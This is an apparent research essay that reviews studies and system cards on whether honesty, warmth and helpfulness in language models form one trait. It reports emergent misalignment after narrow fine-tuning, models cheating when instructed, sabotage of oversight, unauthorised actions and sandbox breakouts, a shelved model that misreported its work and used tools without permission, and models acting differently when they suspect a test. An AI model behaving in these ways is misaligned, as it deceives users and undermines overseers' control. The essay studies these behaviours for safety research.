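Suppose a model starts out assigning a 1% probability to its own character being malicious, and a malicious character gives dangerous advice half the time, while a decent one does so 1% of the time. One piece of dangerous advice raises that probability to about 34%, and a second to 96%. Fine-tuning does not literally apply this rule, but the example shows why bad advice about cars could be such strong evidence about character.

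According to this explanation, the common factor comes from how people write about villains. Dishonest villains in fiction are seldom kind in other ways, so a model that becomes more like a villain acquires several vices at once.

The factor does not affect all behaviors equally. Steering with the toxic persona increased illegal suggestions but not false statements, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce false statements. The ten features with the most control over misalignment had directions more similar than expected by chance, but they were not interchangeable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found broad but uneven misalignment. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's activations before the narrow training.

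### What happens to honesty

Malicious answers are not the same as lies, so these results don't show what happens to honesty. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.1-8B on correct or faulty answers about code, mathematics and medicine, then tested it on the honesty benchmark MASK. On questions about facts, its honesty score was 34.3 after training on faulty mathematics and 56.9 after correct mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. Faulty code lowered honesty on a disinformation test from 71.2 to 36.8, but faulty mathematics raised it.

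Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, which compares a model's reasoning with its final answer. The table gives the share of deceptive responses.

| Subject of the training | Correct answers | Subtly wrong answers | Severely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Deception was higher after all six kinds of faulty training. But judging from the percentages, the test had about 180 questions, so a difference of less than about nine points could be chance. Only training on severely wrong medical advice produced a larger difference. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and found that both dishonesty and deception rose in all of them.

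A small share of bad data can make a model less honest. When Hu and colleagues mixed 1% of faulty medical answers into ordinary training data, honesty fell by 25% in one small Qwen model but by only 8% in Llama. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5% and 30.6% with 30%, so it did not rise steadily with the share of bad data.

These experiments are weaker evidence for a general goodness trait than they seem, because training a model on wrong answers trains it to say false things. If the model then lies under pressure, its dishonesty may have spread from one setting to another, which we would also expect if honesty were a separate trait. A better test would be to train a model to tell harmless lies and see whether it becomes malicious.

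In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on false but harmless answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, at five levels of wrongness. When the false answers were about arithmetic, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The models still tended to prefer the true answer on multiple-choice questions, so they had apparently learned to write things they did not believe.

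Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then taught the model false versions of 12 facts from recent news, using two kinds of text. The first kind came from instructions to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The second kind described a world in which the false version was true, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the first kind, misalignment correlated at .96 with how strongly the model still represented the true version internally, excluding one exception.

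An honest but misinformed person would repeat the false version, but only a liar would assert it while believing the true one. The result therefore fits the idea that training selects a character, and it is the clearest evidence that dishonesty leads to other vices in a language model. Belief does not fully explain the result, because the second kind of text caused less misalignment even when the model had retained the true version equally well.

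Training a model to cheat does not always make it malicious. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming problems, the models became more deceptive, made up more facts and more often sabotaged attempts to oversee them, but they gave no malicious answers on the main test. In human terms, low Fairness spread to other kinds of dishonesty but not to malice, which is what we would expect if honesty is a separate trait. However, the toxic persona feature was somewhat more active in these models too.

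### Persona vectors

A persona vector is an activation direction for a character trait, and it offers a way to see which traits change during training. Chen and others introduced the method, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used it to compare models before and after training on false answers. For each trait $j$, the shift is

$$\text{shift}_j = \frac{\bar h_{\text{after}}\cdot v_j - \bar h_{\text{before}}\cdot v_j}{\sigma_j}$$

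where $\bar h$ is the model's average activation on neutral questions, $v_j$ is the persona vector scaled to a length of one, and $\sigma_j$ is the usual spread of scores along it. A shift of 2 means that the model has moved two standard deviations towards the trait.

Of eight traits, dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism shifted most in all four subjects, and they shifted more when the answers were more wrong. These three traits resemble low Honesty-Humility more than bad temper or general unpleasantness. The eight also included an evil vector, which shifted less than these three.

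Researchers derive each vector from a written definition of the trait, and the definitions can overlap. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines evil as trying to harm, manipulate and cause suffering out of malice, sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement, and hallucination as making up facts to seem knowledgeable. A manipulative flatterer would fit the first two definitions. If a model moves along several of these vectors at once, this overlap may be part of the reason.

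The vectors respond to falsehood in a text as well as to the model's character. The two kinds of text about false news scored about equally on every persona vector, although one caused much more misalignment. So the vectors can show that a model has learned to say false things, but they are a poor guide to how malicious it will become.

### Rewarding good behaviour

If traits share a common factor, training a model in some good behaviours should also improve others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They defined 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that called for them. Rewards for these traits made up 5% of one model's training. A second model received only the standard training, with the same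 amount of computing power.

The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including MASK and DeceptionBench, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and the losses on three. In a stricter experiment, the rewarded conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 14% to 40%.

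Refusals explain some of this, because a model that refuses to answer cannot lie. The rewarded model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the other model. But among questions that both models answered, the rewarded model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. A greater limitation is that the rewards covered honesty along with the other virtues, so the experiment cannot show that kindness makes a model honest. It does show that honesty learned in one subject carries over to others.

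The same study did separate honesty from helpfulness. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it only for being helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of 10 representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. Training a model to be helpful apparently does little to improve its other virtues, as we would expect if they are separate traits.

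*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) took a model that had learned compassion for animals and fine-tuned it on a set of helpful answers. Its compassion score fell from 60.2% to 35.7%, while fine-tuning on code left the score about the same. The part of the score for epistemic humility, which is closer to honesty than compassion is, fell from 100% to 50%. The test had only 30 questions in English, spread over 13 parts, so the fall in humility is based on very few answers.

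### Training models to be warm

The best-known evidence of a conflict comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Qwen model and a Mistral model.

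An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), contains the instructions for the rewriting, which were to use the voice of a close and supportive friend who reassures the user and validates their feelings.

All five models then made more mistakes. The error rate rose by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions. The overall increase across tasks and models was 7.4 points. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise the increases as 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

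The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. For example, if a user felt down and said the Earth was flat, a warm model might sympathise and then agree.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, to check whether any fine-tuning would increase errors. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm training left general knowledge and mathematical skill mostly intact, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. A single goodness factor would have predicted a general decline if warmth were a change for the worse, or fewer errors if it were a virtue, and neither occurred.

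Most of these tests measure accuracy, and some of the errors were probably sincere. The larger effects when users stated a false belief are better evidence about honesty, because a model that can answer correctly but agrees with the user is being sycophantic. But such sycophancy is closer to a white lie than to fraud, and white lies do not clearly separate Honesty-Humility from Agreeableness in people either.

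### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a copy on the original, unrewritten replies. Shi and Mehreen's team did this with three small models and 15,870 conversations, nearly ten times as many as in the earlier study.

Their results on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medical questions support the objection. Average accuracy across the three models and three tests fell by 5.9 points after warm training and by 6.3 points after training on the original replies, so warmth explains almost none of the loss in these small models.

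This doesn't fully refute the earlier result, because the cold-trained models had kept their accuracy. Those models were larger and were trained on far fewer conversations, so they may have forgotten less. Also, only the warm replies had been rewritten, and rewriting may have improved them in ways other than warmth. Warmth could therefore make larger models somewhat less accurate, even if forgetting explains the loss in small ones.

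Shi and colleagues also ran MASK, which tests honesty rather than accuracy. Besides the ordinary conversations, they used questions similar to those in their tests. In some versions all the replies were warm, and in others the tone depended on the subject, such as a firm tone when the user was wrong and a warm one when the user needed emotional support. The table gives the honesty scores in per cent.

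| Training | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 31 | 68 |
| Ordinary conversations, original tone | 34 | 63 | 42 |
| Ordinary conversations, warm throughout | 42 | 65 | 57 |
| Ordinary conversations, varied tone | 70 | 68 | 72 |
| Test-like questions, warm throughout | 27 | 22 | 55 |
| Test-like questions, varied tone | 42 | 51 | 62 |

Even without any change of tone, fine-tuning raised honesty by 32 points in Qwen and lowered it by 26 in DeepSeek. Both changes are much larger than the differences of up to about 12 points that could be due to chance with 125 questions. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original therefore provides little evidence about the effect of warmth.

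Warm replies did not reduce honesty in any of the three models compared with the original tone. But models with a varied tone were more honest than uniformly warm ones in all six comparisons. Warm training on the test-like questions also lowered honesty in every model, while hardly affecting accuracy on common misconceptions. This last result does not fit well with the paper's title, and suggests that warmth can make a model less likely to say what it believes even when its knowledge is unharmed. However, the test-like questions had no neutral-tone version, and the varied tone included practice at firmly correcting users, which may account for part of the difference.

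The two studies also found different effects of users' emotions. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more errors when users expressed sadness. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to their questions, honesty on MASK rose by 5 to 24 points in all six models, but medical reasoning got worse in five of them. An upset user may therefore make a model more honest but less accurate on medical questions, which is another reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of honesty.

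### Making models more honest and measuring warmth

If warmth and honesty conflict, more honest models should also be colder. *FIGS* (2026) comes closest to testing this, although it changed the models' instructions instead of training them. It gave eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a prompt that told them to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight, but seven also failed more often to validate users when they should have. Such failures had been rare without the prompt.

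Part of the problem could be that models respond to a demand for accuracy as if it also called for a cold tone. However, a second prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two of the four models that received it, so the wording of the instructions explains only part of the conflict.

Training can separate warmth from giving in to users. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary warmth training made models less safe, while training with a disagreeable persona made them safer and also made their replies warmer than before in every model. Before training, the activation directions for warmth and for complying with unsafe requests were similar in Llama but already fairly unrelated in Mistral and Qwen. Training made them less similar in all four models. Complying with unsafe requests is different from lying, but both can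 come from a tendency to please the user.

### How a common factor and separate traits can coexist

The two sets of experiments seem to contradict each other, since bad advice about cars affects nearly everything and a warm tone affects rather little. They are compatible if a quality depends on both a common factor and something of its own. When training changes a model, the change in quality $j$ is then

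$$\Delta y_j = \lambda_j\,\Delta G + \Delta s_j$$

where $\Delta G$ is the change in the common factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the quality depends on it, and $\Delta s_j$ is the change in what is specific to that quality. Dangerous advice and deliberate falsehoods produce a large $\Delta G$, so many qualities move together. A friendlier style changes mainly the specific part of warmth, and with it a model's readiness to contradict people.

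The idea that training selects a character explains why. Dangerous advice is strong evidence of a malicious character, but warm and accurate replies could come from a good doctor, a loyal friend or a salesman trying to win a customer's trust. Such replies are weak evidence about honesty, so training on them should do little to change how honest a model is in general.

The common factor also seems to be narrower than general positivity. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that general knowledge was almost unaffected in models that had become malicious, and Hu and colleagues found the same for mathematics and programming. A factor behind all desirable qualities should have lowered competence too. Instead, a lack of concern for truth and for other people spread, so the factor looks more like the dark factor in people than like a halo effect.

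The factor's apparent strength depends on what researchers train models to do. Nearly all the measured traits will shift together if the experiments cover only insecure code, bad medical advice and lies, but almost none will if they cover only changes of tone. The choice of training data matters as much here as the choice of questionnaire items does in factor analysis.

An experiment that trained only honesty would be more informative. Researchers could reward a model for truthful answers to questions unrelated to feelings, keep its tone constant, and then measure its warmth, patience and willingness to cheat. If a common factor underlies these traits, the model should become warmer, more patient and less willing to cheat. If honesty in models is instead like Honesty-Humility in people, the model should cheat less, but its warmth and patience should stay about the same.

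## Tests of AI models where honesty conflicts with helpfulness

Researchers can also separate honesty from helpfulness by testing finished models in situations where one answer can't be both.

### Why the two have to conflict

Suppose a user asks a model whether her tax return is complete, and it is. An honest model will say yes, and so will a model that only tries to please her. If she has left out €3,000 of rent, the honest model will tell her so and the pleasing one may not. A simple way to write this is that the model tells the truth when

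$$h + s\,p > 0$$

where $h$ is the strength of its tendency to tell the truth, $p$ is the strength of its tendency to please or obey, and $s$ is +1 if the truth is welcome and −1 if it is not. When the truth is welcome, a model with no honesty at all still gives the right answer. When it is unwelcome, the model tells the truth only if $h$ is greater than $p$. Economic games work similarly, since they reveal a player's honesty only when exploiting someone pays.

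A test where honesty conflicts with helpfulness shows only which tendency is stronger. A model that lies to the user may place little weight on honesty, or it may be fairly honest but extremely obedient. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a separate measure of obedience, such as how readily the model does tedious but harmless work.

### Instructions to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, adapted a die-roll task used with people so that honesty could conflict with helpfulness. Participants earned one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two and so on, over ten rolls. In one of the experiments, 390 people wrote instructions telling an agent how to report the rolls for them. Another 975 people acted as agents and earned more if they followed the instructions. The machine agents were GPT-4, GPT-4o,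 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

People and models nearly always complied with requests for honest reports, but they differed when asked to cheat fully by reporting the highest number every time. Llama complied with 79% of these requests and each of the other three models with 98%. In a second experiment, the agents declared income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two experiments, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money.

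People might have worded their requests to machines differently from their requests to other people, so Köbis and colleagues also gave the models the instructions written for people, and vice versa. The models still cheated, and many of the people still refused.

These models were helpful in the narrow sense that they did what they were told, but they may not have lacked honesty entirely. They refused to cheat more often in the tax experiment, where the request was just as explicit, so obedience can't have been the only influence on them. Köbis and colleagues suggest that tax evokes well-known ethical norms. A model may treat a die roll worth a few cents as a harmless game. But developers also train models to refuse help with crimes, so a model could refuse to evade tax without having any general tendency to tell the truth.

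Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings added to the instructions. One reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another that a false report of a die roll is dishonest, and the third forbade misreporting. They tried each warning in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, and at the end of the user's message. The ban in the user's message worked best. It multiplied the odds of complying with the dishonest instructions by 0.008, which would reduce a compliance rate of 98% to about 28%. If the models had only failed to notice that they were lying, a reminder should have worked about as well as the ban. The difference suggests that much of the improvement was obedience to a new instruction.

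GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to dissuade. Köbis and colleagues think newer models may have had more training in pleasing users, which would mean a higher $p$ and not necessarily a lower $h$. They did not measure $p$, $h$ or warmth separately. Three of the four models were at exactly 98%, which left almost no variation for another trait to explain. All four models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones would comply.

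Dishonesty can also please users. In a supplementary study, people choosing an agent based on its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. When people could set a simple program's goal on a dial from accuracy to profit, only about 15% asked for honest reports, compared with 95% who were honest when reporting the rolls themselves. A developer that measured helpfulness by such users' satisfaction would reward the model for cheating.

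### Lying and being wrong

In the die-roll task the model knows the true number, but on most other subjects a false answer may be a sincere mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore also checks what the model believes. The paper argues that many earlier tests of honesty measured accuracy instead.

Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it tells a tourist this, it is wrong but honest. If someone then instructs it to mislead the tourist and it answers "Canberra", it has lied, even though the answer is correct. An accuracy test would pass only the second answer, whereas MASK would count that answer as a lie.

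*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* describes six kinds of pressure in the benchmark, which has more than 1,500 examples. Some examples give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else, so it must disobey one party to be honest with another. Others ask it to invent statistics, produce disinformation or continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In another kind, the model has already said something false and can repeat it or admit the mistake. Honesty conflicts with obedience in only some of these examples. Continuing a false draft can also be an ordinary writing task, and a model that treats it as fiction isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

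Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Many leading models did well on existing truthfulness tests but lied readily under pressure. This result, like those of the training experiments, suggests that any common factor in language models does not include competence. The benchmark doesn't measure warmth, so it can't show whether the more honest models were also friendlier.

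The finding dates from March 2025, and developers have since trained their models specifically against deception. Most newer published scores are for models that researchers had modified or were about to modify, such as the three small models in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Those scores don't show whether the relationship between size and honesty still holds among the most capable models.

### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors

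For current models, most of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports in which developers describe their tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests in which an honest answer means admitting failure. One gives the model programming tasks chosen to elicit claims of work it hasn't done. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. The other test gives the model a broken search tool and a question that calls for a web search. Sol failed to mention the problem in its final answer about ten times as often as Astra.

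In another test, which resembles a cheating task, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a second solution in the testing equipment. Taking that solution would be cheating. Sol made a substantial attempt to get it in 55.4% of cases. Astra never tried, even though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

Astra also made fewer factual errors than Sol and refused fewer harmless requests, so it was both more honest and more helpful. A common factor could explain this, but with only two models, the same one would do better on two unrelated qualities half the time by chance.

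OpenAI tested four models in simulated offices, where they used email, browsers and sales software. The table shows the percentage of cases with each kind of unwanted outcome when the models weren't given the rules that tell a deployed model when to ask for approval.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 33.5 | 24.6 | 38.0 | 6.8 |
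| Leaked data | 15.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 4.3 |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 15.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 1.7 |
| Weakened security | 7.3 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Destructive actions | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Disrupted services | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Circumvented restrictions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Astra does best on every row, Terra is second or tied for second, and only Luna and Sol change places. This consistency looks like a general factor of carefulness, but none of the rows measures lying, sycophancy or warmth, so the table can't show whether honesty belongs to that factor. There are also only four models, so a correlation of .80 between two measures would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.70 to nearly 1.

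The differences also depend on instructions. Once the models had the rules about asking for approval, unauthorised transactions fell to 4.6% for Terra and 4.3% for Astra, which removed most of Astra's advantage over Terra on that measure. Some apparent differences in character may only reflect how models behave without being told what is allowed.

### Recent Claude models

Anthropic relies heavily on an automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes a version in which one model plays the user and invents tool results in about 2,300 sessions. Another model then scores the tested model on roughly 30 dimensions, including honesty and character.

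Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best audit results of any to date. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it improved on recent Claude models on nearly every measure. These results would fit a common factor, but other tests of the same model fit it less well. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious ones least often. It seems to have become more compliant in general on security tasks, while its overall audit results improved.

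In direct comparisons from earlier releases, honesty and warmth rose together in one model, while in another honesty improved and warmth fell slightly. *Section 4a*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that deceptive behaviour fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6 while warmth and humour increased. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or lecture the user.

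A model can also become more honest while becoming less safe in other ways. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card by the blogger thezvi, notes considerable gains in honesty but some loss of resistance to prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents. The review attributes the loss to Anthropic's removal of some training that had encouraged dishonesty. If that is right, the conflict came from a particular set of training examples, and a different set might improve both honesty and resistance to prompt injections.

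### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also went beyond its permitted tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used outside tools and services without asking.

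According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was otherwise more useful, with better performance on complex tasks and less "model laziness", or stopping before the work was finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

OpenAI therefore judged honesty separately from usefulness. Capability and honesty both improved from Sol to Astra, but from Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra, capability improved while honesty got worse. More capable models can evidently be either more or less honest, presumably depending on what their training rewards.

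Training a model to finish its work no matter what could lead it to overstep its permissions and then report more success than it had. In terms of the formula, $p$ may have risen while $h$ stayed the same. OpenAI similarly interprets misreporting as a plausible sign that a model puts finishing the task above other considerations. But overstepping and misreporting also resemble low Fairness and low Sincerity, so a fall in something like Honesty-Humility would have produced both problems too. The press reports don't include rates for either problem, and OpenAI has said it will investigate the cause.

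### What could produce misleading scores

People in a die-roll cheating task know that nobody else can see the die, but models can't be sure they are unobserved, and they increasingly recognise tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did.

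Anthropic also looks for such suspicions in a model's internal activity. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this affect a choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's report gives little idea of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

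Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and reran its audit. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects on other tests. Models that suspect a test may therefore resist bad requests more than they would in ordinary use, which would make their honesty look stronger relative to their obedience than it is. The effect was modest, but newer models suspect tests more often.

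Developers mostly score their own models, and they have a commercial interest in good results. Outside evaluators offer some protection, and the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. The audit also uses one model to score many qualities of another, so a pleasing tone in a conversation may raise the scores for warmth, honesty and helpfulness together. An improvement on nearly every measure could then be partly a halo effect in the judge model's scoring.

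Shared training can also make qualities correlate when neither affects the other. Anthropic placed Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed environment for running a model's code) and gave them tasks that they could mostly solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The three newest models have by far the lowest rates, so anything else Anthropic improved over the same months, even the warmth of the replies, would appear to correlate with staying inside the sandbox.

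The size of this false correlation is easy to estimate. If release date accounts for half of the variation in honesty and half of the variation in warmth, and nothing else connects them, the two will correlate at

$$r = \sqrt{.5}\times\sqrt{.5} = .50$$

which is more than the correlation between Honesty-Humility and HEXACO Agreeableness in people.

### A study that could decide the question

Nobody appears to have tested many models on honesty, warmth and helpfulness separately, in situations where lying pays. The first difficulty is finding enough models. Models from the same developer resemble each other, so each additional one provides less new information. If a study has $n$ models, $m$ from each developer, its effective size for a correlation between honesty and warmth is roughly

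$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_h\,\rho_w}$$

where $\rho_h$ and $\rho_w$ measure how alike one developer's models are in honesty and in warmth. With 200 models from ten developers and a value of .7 for both, the study would be worth only about 19 independent models.

A better approach would be to fine-tune 200 copies of one openly available model, each on a random selection from a large pool of training sets. Some sets would reward admitting mistakes, and others would reward a friendly tone or persistence with difficult work. Because the sets would be assigned at random, release dates and company habits could not produce a correlation. With 200 copies, a correlation of .25 would have a 95% interval of about .12 to .38. Researchers could then check the result on released models from as many developers as possible.

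To test the conflict itself, each copy could use a software tool to draw a random number and then report it. Higher reports would earn the user a bonus or the model a better score. The software would record the number, so researchers could identify every false report without having to allow for luck, as they do in human studies. Each scenario would also need a matching version in which the true report earned the most. This would distinguish cheating, where a model misreports only when doing so earns more, from errors, which would probably appear in both versions.

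Tests of helpfulness, warmth and patience should not also measure honesty. Researchers could measure helpfulness with harmless tasks that can be completed honestly. Raters who haven't seen a model's other results could judge its warmth in conversations that give it no reason to lie, and its patience with rude users. To reduce the effect of test awareness, researchers could embed some of the conflicts between honesty and helpfulness in ordinary office work and check the model's internal activity for signs of that awareness.

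Researchers would also need a second measure of honesty on an unrelated task, such as whether a model admits to a mistake in a report it has written. If honesty is a separate trait, this measure should predict false reports of the random number, and warmth and patience should add almost nothing to the prediction. If a general goodness factor is responsible, the warmer, more patient and more helpful copies should also lie less, and much of the apparent effect of honesty should disappear once the analysis controls for those qualities. If helpfulness works against honesty, the most helpful copies should misreport more often than the others, but only when a false report benefits someone.
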